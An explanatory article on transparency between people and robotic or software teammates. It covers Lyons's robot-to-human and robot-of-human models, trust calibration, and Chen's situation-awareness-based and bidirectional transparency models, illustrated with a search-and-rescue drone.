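# What a machine teammate should communicate: robot-to-human, robot-of-human and bidirectional transparency

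## What is transparency between a person and a machine teammate?

In research on people who work with robots and software agents, transparency is the communication by which a person and a machine come to know each other's state, reasoning, intentions and limits. For example, a search drone might stop and hover for a long time over a disaster area. Without transparency, its operator can't tell from the screen whether it has found a casualty and is checking for signs of life, or has broken down. The operator should leave it alone in the first case, but somebody should take over the controls in the second.

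The example adapts one from Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. His paper *Being Transparent about Transparency* (2013) breaks a rescue mission into steps, from locating the emergency to returning to base. The long hover makes sense if the robot reports that it has reached the step "identify life signs", but an operator who believes it is on its way home would take the hover as a sign of a fault.

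Simpler machines seldom puzzle people in this way. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare two machines a pilot might depend on. An autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily check, such as holding the heading and altitude the pilot has set. With an autonomous drone as wingman, the pilot would have to give up control and trust the drone to help when it matters. The drone could be called a machine teammate, meaning a robot or software agent that pursues shared goals with a person and chooses some of its own actions. Lyons and colleagues concede that the boundary is subjective, since both machines run on algorithms. The practical difference is how well the person can predict them, which depends partly on how people give orders. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) observe that as robots gain autonomy, people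 can tell them what to do without saying how, which can lead to unexpected behaviour.

### What the word covers

Authors disagree about whether transparency is a property of the machine or a state of the person. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts an older definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, defines it as the operator's awareness of an agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The difference matters to anyone who tests a display, because a screen can show every fact about a drone and the operator may still learn nothing from it. Treating transparency as communication requires both that the machine send information and that the person take it in.

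Elsewhere, transparency often means openness to inspection, as when a company publishes its source code, discloses its training data or makes public who answers for a system's decisions. The National Academies' committee lists organisational, data and algorithmic transparency among the meanings in use, and distinguishes them from what a person needs in order to oversee a system at work. A programmer who had a week to study the drone's full source code might work out every condition under which it hovers, but the operator needs to know within minutes which of those conditions holds now.

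Readability also depends on the reader. Merry, Riddle and Warren (*A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*, 2021) point out that doctors with the right training can interpret a small predictive model that many of their patients would not understand. They therefore want anyone who calls a system explainable to state the audience, the language and the purpose. For example, the drone's source code may explain the drone to a programmer, but probably not to its operator.

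The National Academies' committee divides a system's transparency into display transparency, which is a real-time understanding of what the machine is doing, and explainability, which looks back at the logic behind an action or recommendation. The distinction is not always sharp, because a machine can explain a recommendation before anyone acts on it, if the person has time to read the explanation. But long explanations are of little use when workload is high, and some systems have produced very long ones. Early expert systems such as MYCIN explained a conclusion by printing a trace of the rules that led to it. Critics use the word "soliloquies" for extreme cases, in which the system gives its entire train of reasoning, at greater length than the listener wanted and perhaps in terms the listener cannot follow.

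Researchers disagree about how much a person can absorb on the spot. Some hold that live displays are more necessary when machines go on learning, because what the operator learned in training goes out of date. The committee reports that others expect people in demanding military settings to have no attention to spare, so they must learn about the machine in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The example of the hovering drone suggests a way to partly settle the dispute. An operator can learn in training that such drones pause to check for life signs, but needs a live report to know that this drone is doing so now.

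### Mental models and situation awareness

The operator brings to the screen a mental model, an internal representation of a task, system or partner that a person uses to explain and predict it. Lyons imagines a robot whose sensors detect life signs less reliably in mountains. An operator whose mental model includes that weakness will doubt a report of "nobody found" from a ridge and may send a human search party, while one who is unaware of it will move on to the next valley. When a machine learns, its capabilities and likely decisions can change, so a mental model that was accurate last month may now lead to wrong predictions.

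Team members need a shared mental model, which is compatible knowledge of the task and the team that lets them predict one another. Lyons and colleagues list four subjects of this knowledge: the equipment, the task, the team's members, and the interactions among them. Knowledge of the equipment and task is taskwork knowledge, such as what the drone's sensors can detect and the order in which it searches. Knowledge of the members and their interactions is teamwork knowledge, such as which partner is good at reading a blurred image and who calls the ambulance.

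Merry and colleagues picture the shared part as the overlap in a Venn diagram. In a team of three, each pair may have something in common even though nothing is common to all three. Some gaps are more dangerous than others. If two people each believe that a critical task is their own, they waste effort by both doing it, but it is worse if each believes that the task is the other's, because then nobody does it. Complete overlap need not be the goal, and Merry and colleagues note that it may not even be the best arrangement. The operator can work well with the drone without knowing how it stabilises itself in wind.

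The term "mental model" applies only loosely to a machine. The closest equivalent is whatever the software stores and uses for prediction, such as a map, a list of mission steps, or perhaps an estimate of how busy the operator is. This information can be compatible or incompatible with what the operator believes, whether or not it resembles human thought.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of the present moment, unlike a mental model, which is standing knowledge. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies use, has three levels: perception of the elements in the environment, comprehension of their meaning, and projection of their status into the near future. Bhaskara gives the example of a military pilot who perceives three enemy aircraft, understands from their spacing and location what they are probably trying to do, and projects how likely they are to attack. The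 drone's operator has little beyond perception, because he or she can see that the drone has not moved but cannot say what that means or what will happen next. Jessie Chen and colleagues later based their Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on these levels.

The National Academies committee relates explanations to live displays through the way mental models and situation awareness support each other. In fast-moving work, a person bases the immediate decision on the display. The committee expects explanations to help mainly later, by improving the mental model the person uses to interpret the next situation.

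### Trust, reliance and workload

An operator who knows what the drone is doing must still decide whether to rely on it. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

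Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and the machine's actual capability. Trust that exceeds capability leads to over-reliance, or misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. Trust that falls short of capability leads to under-reliance, or disuse. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. More trust is therefore not a sign of success by itself, since a display that made every operator trust a drone more would do harm wherever the drone was wrong.

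Experimenters usually measure trust calibration by counting how often people rely on a machine when it is right and override it when it is wrong. This is sensible, but factors other than trust also affect the score. An operator who ignores a good recommendation because of overwork gets the same score as one who ignores it out of distrust.

A single overall level of trust would also be too coarse. Lee and See add the idea of specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An operator might rightly trust the drone to fly itself but distrust its life-sign detector, or trust the detector over open fields but not over mountains. To make these distinctions, a person needs information about the machine's parts and the conditions, not just an average for the whole machine.

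Lee and See sort the information on which trust can rest under three headings, which Lee and Neville Moray had proposed in 1992:

- Performance is what the machine does. It covers current and past operation, including reliability, predictability and ability. For the drone, this includes its record of finding casualties.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. An operator who knows that the drone looks for body heat can foresee trouble among sun-warmed rocks.
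- Purpose is why the designers built the machine, and whether people are using it within that intent. A drone built to survey damaged roofs may fly well and still be a poor choice for finding people.

People use one kind of information about a machine to infer another. An operator may infer from a run of successes that the method is sound, or from the designers' intent that the machine should do well at the task. Trust suffers when these kinds of information are inconsistent. Trust based on several kinds tends to be less volatile than trust based on one, and can survive a disappointment. Much of the support for these claims comes from studies of trust between people, which Lee and See acknowledge are difficult to apply to machines. Even so, their scheme gives a designer a reason to offer more than a success rate, because an operator who has nothing else to go on has little with which to interpret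 the first failure.

All this information takes attention to absorb. Workload is the demand a job places on a person's limited mental capacity, and Bhaskara describes how supervising several unmanned vehicles at once can raise it. The operator may then lose situation awareness, or rely on the machines too readily because checking them has become too demanding. A message from the drone could reduce workload by sparing the operator some guesswork, or increase it by adding more to read. Lyons himself warns that too much information, or an unintuitive display, may confuse and frustrate people.

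### How researchers used the word before 2013

Lyons criticised earlier researchers for studying small parts of transparency one at a time. Kim and Hinds (2006), for example, treated it as the user's understanding of why a robot had behaved unexpectedly. Lyons reports that they found transparency affected people's judgements more when the robot had greater autonomy, with people blaming the robot more and other parties less. Lyons concludes that transparency will matter more as machines become more autonomous. However, the finding concerns blame and does not show whether people worked better with the robot.

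In their 2009 study of an automated combat identification system, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands took the relevant information to be the system's reliability. Users who had this information could better calibrate their trust when other information was uncertain.

Lyons describes a study by Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), *The role of trust in automation reliance*, in which people used an imperfect automated aid to find a target in pictures of wooded scenery. Their trust fluctuated after the aid made mistakes, and it recovered faster when they had learned why the aid failed. Lyons counts this as help with calibrating trust, but a quick recovery is good calibration only if the aid deserves that trust.

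These three uses leave out much of what the hovering drone's operator needs. The operator could learn from a reliability figure how often such drones break down, but not whether this one has. Reasons for error help only once somebody knows an error has occurred. An explanation of odd behaviour comes closest, but it arrives after the behaviour has caused alarm. The drone would have caused no alarm if it had reported its current step all along. All three uses also cover only what a person learns about the machine, not what the machine learns about the person.

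Lyons coined the term robot-to-human transparency for the information a machine gives a person about itself, its task, its reasoning and its surroundings. He also coined robot-of-human transparency, for the information the machine gives the person about its understanding of that person and of the division of labour. Human-to-robot transparency is what the person tells the machine about their own goals, reasoning, state and expectations.

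## What does Lyons's model ask a robot to communicate?

Lyons divides these two kinds of transparency into six "models", each roughly a body of information about one subject. Robot-to-human transparency has an intentional model, a task model, an analytical model and an environment model. Robot-of-human transparency has a teamwork model and a human state model.

Lyons's first reason for telling people so much is that they may blame robots unfairly. He cites Kahn and colleagues (2012) as evidence that people hold robots accountable for their mistakes, or at least more accountable than an appliance such as a toaster. He thinks these judgements would be more accurate if people knew the robot's abilities, its intent and the constraints of its situation. For example, an operator might blame a drone for missing a casualty under trees that no drone could have seen through.

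Lyons proposes the six models and supports them with examples and analogies. The paper reports no experiment, and he notes that few studies had examined how transparency affects the performance of people and robots together. He describes what a robot should convey but does not specify the wording, so any exact message for his search-and-rescue drone is an illustration.

### What the robot tells the person about itself and its surroundings

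The intentional model covers why the designers built the robot and, in broad terms, how it behaves towards people. Lyons includes it because people guess a robot's function from its appearance, and the guess can fail. A cleaning robot may look like a maid, but software inside a car has no body from which users could guess its function. A robot may also have several users, some of whom know little about it. A person who knows the robot's purpose can make sense of its individual actions. The drone might report, "My job is to find living casualties. I do not record damage to buildings." An engineer who read this would not assume that the roofs the drone ignored were sound.

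Lyons compares the rules of conduct in this model to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The rules are general priorities, not instructions for a particular task. If a robot can override a person's order, the person should know this, including when and why it might happen. The drone's message could be, "I will refuse an order to land if I detect people below me." Lyons argues that knowing someone's moral outlook helps us decide quickly whether we can work with them, and he expects the same to be true of robots. The analogy is imperfect because a robot's programmed rules may give no guidance in a situation its programmers never considered.

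The task model is about the job in hand. It includes the robot's understanding of the task, its current goal, its progress, its capabilities and its errors. Lyons's rescue mission has seven steps:

1. Identify the location of the emergency.
2. Calculate the best route.
3. Travel there.
4. Search for victims.
5. Identify their life signs.
6. Notify emergency personnel.
7. Return to base.

During the long hover, the drone could report, "Step five of seven: checking for life signs." To report progress, the robot must also represent its goal and track how far it has got. Lyons concedes that this may be very complex for tasks that are not physical. A drone can measure how much of a valley it has covered, but measuring how close a program is to finding the cause of an accident would be harder.

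Capabilities belong in the task model because they vary with the conditions. For example, the drone might warn its operator, "This area is mountainous, and my sensors are weaker here." Lyons notes that the operator could then send a human search party, use a different machine, or let the drone carry on, knowing that its performance may suffer.

The warning is useful even if the drone carries on. Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a casualty is in the valley, and the drone never raises a false alarm. If it detects 90% of casualties, a report of "nobody found" reduces the chance that someone is there to about 2%. If it detects only 50% of them in the mountains, the same report reduces it only to about 11%. An operator who knew only the drone's average success rate could not tell these cases apart.

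Lyons also expects people to calibrate their reliance much better if a robot can identify its own mistakes. The drone might report, "My heat camera was off when I passed the farm. Treat the farm as unsearched." Without that message, the operator would have no reason to send anyone back to the farm.

The analytical model explains how the robot reaches its decisions. Robots can process more data than people can, and Lyons worries that users, especially those who aren't computer scientists, will be confused about how they do it. He imagines a drone that combines satellite images with readings from ground sensors to work out where an emergency is. It could tell the operator, "I chose this area by combining satellite images with ground sensors." If the operator has heard that someone has tampered with the ground sensors, this message gives them a reason to take more manual control of the drone's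 navigation.

The drone can warn the operator that it performs poorly in mountains only if it has information about that weakness. But it can explain that its method relies on the ground sensors without having any information that they are unsafe, and the operator can supply that fact. Lyons expects knowledge of a robot's method to be most useful when it is unclear what to do.

The environment model covers terrain, weather, possible hostility and time limits. Reporting these conditions improves a distant operator's situation awareness. Lyons also thinks people can calibrate their reliance on the robot better if they know it has registered the conditions. In his example, hostile activity forces a robot to fly higher, where its sensors work less well. The robot could report, "I have climbed to avoid gunfire. My sensors are less effective at this height."

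The messages about altitude and mountains both combine a condition with its effect on the sensors, yet Lyons discusses mountains under the task model and altitude under the environment model. This overlap does little harm if designers use the models as a checklist. It would be a mistake to give each model a separate screen, though, because reading "mountainous terrain" in one window is of little help to an operator who must find its effect on the sensors in another.

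The time limits come from Lyons's interest in military missions, which often have long quiet periods and short bursts of activity. Robots don't get bored during the quiet periods as soldiers do, but they still have to adapt when demand suddenly rises. On a rescue mission, the drone might report, "I have 40 minutes of daylight left and two areas to search." The operator could then choose between the areas before it is too late to search either.

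### What the robot tells the person about the person and the team

In the teamwork model, Lyons asks the robot to convey which tasks are its own, which are the person's, and its current level of autonomy. Lyons borrows a framework from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), who divide work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. They also describe levels of automation, from complete human control to full autonomy.

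A drone's level of autonomy can differ between stages, so a single label such as "autonomous" would not be enough. The drone may collect and analyse images by itself but need permission to act on them. It could tell the operator, "I search and flag possible casualties. You confirm them. I will not move to another area without your approval." The operator can then predict that the drone will wait, and Lyons cites Muir (1994) for the view that predictability is an important source of trust. He also recommends that the team agree on norms for handling uncertainty and change, especially when one person supervises several robots. Otherwise, one drone might wait for approval that the operator believes it doesn't need.

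The human state model covers the person's cognitive, emotional and physical condition, and Lyons gives an example of each. If the robot senses that the person has too much to do, it might recommend raising its own autonomy while the person recovers and deals with the most important tasks. If it senses frustration, anger or fear, it might ask whether the person needs help or more information. If it senses fatigue, it might alert the person, or take control if the fatigue could endanger safety. For the drone, a message about workload could be, "You have missed three alerts and may be overloaded. Shall I choose the next area myself?"

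Lyons bases this part on what effective human teammates do and on safety systems in cars. He cites Inagaki (2008) for three types of car system, which draw the driver's attention to a neglected part of driving, warn the driver to make the right decision, or act when the driver has failed to. These comparisons explain why a machine should detect a person's state, but they give less reason for it to report what it has detected. The teamwork model gives a better reason. If the drone raised its own autonomy without telling the operator, because the operator seemed overloaded, the operator would be wrong about who was choosing the search area.

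In both robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency, the robot sends the message and the person receives it. Readers easily misunderstand the direction of the second because "human" in its name refers to the subject of the message rather than the receiver.

| Kind of transparency | Sender | Receiver | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-to-human | Drone | Operator | The drone, its task and its surroundings | "I am checking for life signs." |
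| Robot-of-human | Drone | Operator | The operator and the division of labour | "You may be overloaded." |
| Human-to-robot | Operator | Drone | The operator's goals, reasoning, state and expectations | "I am tired. Search the next area without me." |

In Lyons's model, the robot communicates robot-of-human factors to the human. A systematic review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reverses this and describes them as information that goes from the human to the automation. A designer who followed the review's description would give the operator a way to enter information instead of adding a report from the robot. The mistake is understandable because the robot must get its information about the person from somewhere, but it can do so without the operator telling it anything, for example through a camera that measures how often the operator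 blinks.

Lyons's 2013 paper suggests that people should be able to switch a robot between levels of automation, and that they might adjust the division of labour on a display. These are ways to control the robot, and Lyons does not develop an account of what people should tell it about themselves. He later addressed communication in both directions in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, which he co-wrote with Holder, Huang and colleagues.

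### Is it enough for the robot to be aware of the person?

Lyons's wording leaves it unclear whether robot-of-human transparency requires the robot to send a message at all. In his paper's abstract, he defines the robot-of-human factors as those of which the system must "communicate an awareness" to its users. He repeats this at the start of his discussion of the person, but by the end of the same paragraph he writes that the team would benefit from "the robot having awareness and understanding" of the person. In his examples, a robot that offers to take on more work is communicating, but one that takes control from a tired driver might do so without explanation.

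The two readings differ on whether a drone is transparent if it detects that its operator is overloaded and quietly sends fewer alerts. The drone is aware of the operator in the sense that it has estimated the operator's workload and acted on the estimate. But the operator doesn't know about the estimate and may take the silence to mean that nothing is happening. Calling this transparency would be odd, since the drone has become harder to understand. Conversely, a drone that displays "You seem busy" every ten minutes without measuring anything communicates an awareness it doesn't have. For robot-of-human transparency, the robot must therefore both estimate the person's state and report that estimate, and the report is of little use if the estimate is wrong.

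Most of Lyons's text supports this interpretation. He introduces both robot-of-human models by describing what the robot should convey or communicate, and he uses the looser phrase about having awareness when explaining what the robot needs to do this. Lyons and Havig (2014) are more explicit in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, asking for a real-time display of the division of labour and another display of the person's workload, stress and performance trends.

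Later authors have nevertheless interpreted robot-of-human transparency both ways. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, takes it to be the awareness of others that the robot communicates to the operator. He adds that information in Lyons's framework always goes from machines to humans. Jessie Chen and colleagues read the teamwork part in a similar way in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), where the agent conveys which tasks belong to the person, which to itself, and which need both. They also describe a robotic mule that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers and displays what it perceives the soldiers to be doing. A soldier who was walking normally and saw "taking cover" on the display would know that the mule had misread the squad's actions.

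*System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a short review, leans towards the other reading. It says that robot-of-human transparency focuses on "the awareness and understanding of information related to humans", and connects this with monitoring people's performance to assist them. The review cites nine works as examples, none of which uses Lyons's term. It also mentions two more, by Casalino and colleagues and by Chang and colleagues, in which the system tells the operator what intention it has recognised. If robot-of-human transparency requires communication, only these two works clearly qualify from the review's descriptions.

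A single paper can also switch between the readings. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer for improved HRI* (Aharony, Krakovski and Edan, 2024) first defines robot-of-human transparency as the robot communicating its awareness of human factors. Its example is a robot that monitors a user's workload so that it can raise an alert or take control. Later, in its own model, the paper groups robot-of-human with human-to-robot transparency, as information that the robot receives from the person and acts on.

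Their robot Gymmy, an exercise trainer for older adults, makes the idea clearer than their definitions do. A camera tracks the user's body, and software counts the correct repetitions of each exercise. In its most transparent setting, Gymmy uses this count and the user's own answers to choose the number of repetitions for the next exercise. It also announces that it is increasing the number because the user succeeded in the previous exercise. The announcement makes the adaptation transparent, because the user learns both what the robot has concluded about them and what it will do as a result.

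*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by using two terms. "Human awareness" is the robot's ability to read and reason about human behaviour, and "transparency" is the quality that makes the robot understandable to people. The drone that quietly reduces its alerts has human awareness but lacks transparency. Lyons's phrase is still useful for describing a robot that makes its reading of a person understandable to that person, because neither of the two terms refers specifically to that case.

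Experiments have done little to settle the usage, because few researchers have built displays from Lyons's model. In the systematic review of agent transparency, eight studies (47%) used the SAT model and only one (6%), on automated driving, used Lyons's. That study's interface showed when autonomous mode was available, which relates to the division of labour, and also helped people understand the vehicle's actions, which is robot-to-human transparency.

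### Training and the interface

Lyons writes about information from the "system", which is broader than the robot. People can receive this information before, during or after they work with the system, mainly through training and the interface. He does not expect the robot to communicate everything during a mission.

Training about the robot suits the intentional and analytical models. Before a flight, an operator can study the drone's purpose and how it chooses search areas, since neither is likely to change mid-flight. For the other models, Lyons recommends training with the robot, either in exercises or on the job. In an exercise, the operator could see how the drone behaves in bad weather, or how it adapts when it detects that the operator is overloaded. Lyons bases this advice on decades of research showing that training helps human teams. It is reasonable to expect human-robot teams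 to benefit too, although he offers no direct evidence that they do.

Lyons does offer evidence that the choice of exercises matters. He reports that in Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), people adopted better strategies for calibrating their trust with unreliable automation than with highly reliable automation, which made them complacent. An operator who has trained only on flights where the drone finds everyone may therefore be poorly prepared for the mountains. Lyons also warns researchers about experiments in which novices use a robot briefly, because people who understand a robot deeply might perceive it and rely on it quite differently.

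In Lyons's account, a robot's interface can use information displays, conversation, or gestures and facial expressions. A display might combine reports by place and time, so that a map shows both where a drone is and where its sensors are weak. It might also show how reliable the drone is, or how the division of labour changes. Conversation would use voice or text. Lyons cites Parasuraman and Miller (2004), who found that people trusted an automated system more and performed better with it when its feedback was patient rather than impatient.

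These findings about style complicate the case for transparency. Lyons reports that the presence of a face on a medical decision aid affected people's trust and the accuracy of their decisions (Pak and colleagues, 2012). A face does not indicate whether the aid's advice is correct. If trust rises after a designer adds both a face and a reliability figure, the rise does not show that people used the figure.

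Lyons warns that displays that fuse a lot of information can confuse and frustrate people, and his own model could easily produce such a display. If four drones each sent one message from each of the six models, their operator would have 24 messages to read. Reports on the operator's state have an additional problem, because a message like "You may be overloaded" arrives when the operator has the least attention to spare. Training can remove some of this reading. An operator who already knows that the drones' sensors are weaker in mountains needs only a short reminder when the drones get there.

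Lyons and Havig add that too much information, or irrelevant information, can increase a person's uncertainty. They recommend fitting the type and amount of information to the situation, but they give no general rule for doing so. Some of their interface ideas put the essentials first, such as a status board like those in hospitals, which would highlight the most important facts about each machine's condition. For example, a drone might be able to monitor its own fuel but not hand over its work to another drone, so the operator would need to notice the low fuel and send a replacement.

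### Shared intent and shared awareness

Lyons and Havig's 2014 paper keeps all six models but regroups them. It defines transparency as a method of establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a human and a machine. Shared intent covers the intentional model, while shared awareness covers the task, analytical and environment models, the model of the person and the model of the team. The main division is now between intent and awareness rather than between messages about the robot and messages about the person.

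Lyons and Havig also expand the part about intent to include the robot's social intent, such as whether it seems benevolent, which people may infer from its gaze, manners or expressions. They recommend that a robot's appearance match its function as far as possible. But appearance can also mislead people about a robot's abilities. In a study they cite, Eyssel and Hegel (2012) found that people considered robots with short hair, a typically male feature, more suitable for repairs and security than robots with long hair, though hair length has no bearing on whether a robot can repair anything.

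Their discussion of changed plans is more useful to the drone's operator. They consider changed plans perhaps the most important case of shared intent in military work, and also apply the idea to disaster relief. A robot searching for survivors after a typhoon would need to be free to leave its planned route. An operator who did not know why it had turned might override it just as it was approaching someone in need. The drone could prevent this by reporting, "I have left the route to check movement on a roof. I will reach the school ten minutes late."

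For shared awareness, Lyons and Havig suggest a diagram of the mission's steps with a marker on the current one. The same diagram could show which steps are the robot's and which are the person's. If the signal fails, the interface could use the robot's earlier waypoints to show the range of places where it might be. They also suggest that if a robot turns up in location C when the person expected it in location A, it should give a quick debrief on when and why the mission changed and what the change did or did not achieve, and leave further detail until the person needs it.

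The robot in location C and the drone that left its route have both changed their plans, but the paper discusses one under shared awareness and the other under shared intent. In practice the operator needs a single message that explains why the plan changed and what follows from it. The headings are therefore more useful as reminders of what to include than for sorting messages.

They also suggest that a robot could show benevolence by saying that its recommendation is "in your best interests based on my assessment of your goals". They present this as a way to convey the robot's intent, but it also reports on the person, so it belongs partly to the older category of robot-of-human transparency. The report is incomplete because it does not state the goals. An operator would hear the same reassurance whether or not the drone had assessed those goals correctly. If the drone instead said "I recommend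 the northern route because you want to search the school first", the operator would have a chance to notice a mistake.

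## What do bidirectional models add?

An operator who notices that a drone has mistaken the mission's goal needs a way to correct it. Lyons's six models cover what the drone should report, but he does not develop the operator's reply. In bidirectional transparency, person and machine inform each other and can correct each other's understanding. The main model of bidirectional transparency, by Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues, began as a model of one-way reporting.

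### The original SAT model

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of an interface. A transparent interface helps an operator comprehend an agent's "intent, performance, future plans, and reasoning process". Their SAT model sorts what the interface should show into three levels:

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing. It covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. On a map, a dashed line might mark a proposed route and turn solid once the operator confirms it.
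- Level 2 is why the agent is doing it. It covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints and opportunities behind its plan. For example, a map might give the largest icons to the vehicles that can reach a target soonest, and fade the icons of those without the right equipment. The operator could then see at a glance why the agent passed over the closest vehicle.
- Level 3 is what the operator should expect. It covers predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions.

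The SAT levels mirror Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection. In Endsley's account, each level of situation awareness builds on the one before, whereas each SAT level can be useful on its own. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, which are levels 1 and 3.

Lyons sorts messages by their subject, while Chen and colleagues sort them by the question they answer. In Chen and colleagues' model, when the drone climbs to avoid gunfire, its new altitude belongs to level 1, the gunfire to level 2, and the risk that its weakened sensors will miss casualties to level 3.

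Level 3 is difficult to display because people misread probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but looks fivefold when displayed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. People also tend to take more risks when a choice is worded as a loss than when it is worded as a gain. The report recommends ranges and graphics over bare numbers, and recommends that military displays give the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. An operator who sees only a 90% chance of success may choose more cautiously than one who sees only a 10% chance of failure, although the forecasts are the same.

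The 2014 report touches on two-way exchange by listing "directability" among the features of a transparent interface. Directability means that operators can modify the agent's assumptions and guide its problem solving. But the three levels describe only information sent to the operator, so a designer could include all three and still give the operator no way to respond.

### Why Chen and colleagues revised it

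In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, Chen's group argue that the original model may not be enough for complex military environments, partly because more agents now learn. An agent that learns from people can use their behaviour and reasoning to improve its understanding of the world, and people can give it more useful information once they see what it lacks.

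Another reason for bidirectional models is that tasks change. A display that explains one recommendation may suit a static decision, but a rescue mission changes while the operator is reading. In *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a report that Chen co-wrote, Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) concede that the experiments on the SAT model had measured static decisions. Each trial was "a frozen slice of time" that did not depend on the one before it.

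Chen's group also wanted the model to fit mixed-initiative systems, in which a person and an agent make decisions together and either may take the lead. In one of their examples, an agent reports that it has planned around three constraints. The operator has seen an intelligence report that the agent cannot access, and knows that the third constraint is unimportant. Without the agent's explanation, the operator might never have learned that this constraint was distorting the plan. But the plan improves only when the operator tells the agent to ignore that constraint.

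The revised model is most relevant to agents that can learn from human input, or at least understand it. A machine that can do neither may still explain itself, and the original three levels would be enough for that.

### How the Dynamic SAT model works

The revision, the Dynamic SAT model, turns the three levels into three connected parts of an agent's decision-making. "Goals and Actions" covers the agent's current goal, status, plan and action. "Reasoning" is the rationale for the plan. "Projections" covers the outcomes the agent predicts and its limitations.

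A change in one part leads to changes in the others. The feed-forward loop runs from goals towards projections, as when a new plan produces a new forecast. The feedback loop runs the other way, as when a failed forecast leads to a new plan. The 2018 paper illustrates both with an imaginary autonomous vehicle that has to visit a tree and a sign:

1. The vehicle chooses to go to the tree first. Its projections now include reaching the tree and exclude reaching the sign. (Goals and Actions change Projections.)
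2. The choice also determines which facts matter. The vehicle's reasoning now concerns the constraints and opportunities on the way to the tree. (Goals and Actions change Reasoning.)
3. The vehicle meets an obstruction. It has a new constraint to reckon with, so its predicted outcome changes. (Reasoning changes Projections.)
4. The vehicle reaches the tree and turns to its next goal, the sign. It compares its earlier predictions with what happened and adds a reason to avoid the obstruction. (Projections change Reasoning.)
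5. With this better knowledge of the ground and of its own abilities, it picks a route to the sign that goes around the obstruction. (Reasoning changes Goals and Actions.)
6. It predicts that it will reach the sign, but gets stuck in a mud puddle on the way. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it replaces its goal with a new one, getting out of the mud. (Projections change Goals and Actions.)

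The new goal starts the feed-forward loop again, since the vehicle now needs different reasoning and a different forecast.

One event can make the whole display out of date. Suppose the vehicle's screen updated the goal to "get out of the mud" but still showed "arriving at the sign in five minutes". Together, the two lines would mislead the operator, even though each had been correct at some moment. Designers can use the loops to identify which other items need checking whenever one changes.

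Bidirectional models do not determine which changes deserve the operator's attention. A vehicle might revise its arrival time every second, and an alert for each revision would be useless. In *Navigating Team Cognition*, Carraway, Chang and colleagues (2023) similarly criticize the original SAT model for not describing how to highlight changes or support negotiation. The 2018 loops describe change, but they don't describe how to do either of these things.

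Carraway and colleagues propose "goal terrain", a shared picture of a plan's goals that highlights differences between what the team expected and what has happened. In their example, one person, two ground robots and a drone must clear a road of a suspicious package before a convoy arrives. The drone can watch for enemy fighters or look for a remote detonator, but not both. If the team finds several packages instead of one, the display would offer alternatives, such as bringing in more resources or diverting the convoy. It would show the predicted outcome of each so that the team could compare them. They offer only a concept and a rough drawing, and leave testing to future work.

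### The person's privileged loop

The mud changes the vehicle's plan only after the vehicle has driven into it, but a person could have warned the vehicle beforehand. Chen's group call this route of influence a "privileged loop" into the agent's decision-making. The person can intervene at any time and at any of the three parts. For example, telling the vehicle to skip the sign would change its goal, telling it that the short cut is muddy after rain would change its reasoning, and telling it that the gate will close before it arrives would change its projection.

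To intervene well, the person must know what the agent has already taken into account. An operator who could not see the planned route would have no reason to mention the mud. The privileged loop therefore depends on the original model's one-way reports.

The 2018 paper therefore recommends a display that lets a person "tweak" every SAT component. A tweak may correct the agent's understanding, instruct it, or supply information it lacks. For example, an operator might drag a route elsewhere on the map, lower the priority of a constraint, or dispute a forecast.

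Barnes and colleagues describe a case in which an agent has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge. The robot falls behind schedule just as watching the bridge becomes more urgent. The operator can either increase the importance of timeliness and then assess the agent's revised plan, or suggest a different plan, such as redirecting a drone, and have the agent assess its likely consequences.

As an example of the first method, suppose the agent scores each machine out of ten for its view of the bridge and for timeliness. The ground robot scores 9 and 3, and the drone scores 5 and 9. If view counts for 70% of the total and timeliness for 30%, the ground robot wins by 7.2 to 6.2. The operator can change this decision without choosing a machine directly. If the operator reverses the weights, the drone wins by 7.8 to 4.8.

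Changing the weights makes sense when the operator knows what matters but not which machine is best, and the new weights can also guide the agent's later choices. Suggesting the drone is quicker if the operator already has it in mind, but the agent may have information about a problem, such as low fuel. If the agent assesses the suggestion, it can report the problem before the drone takes off.

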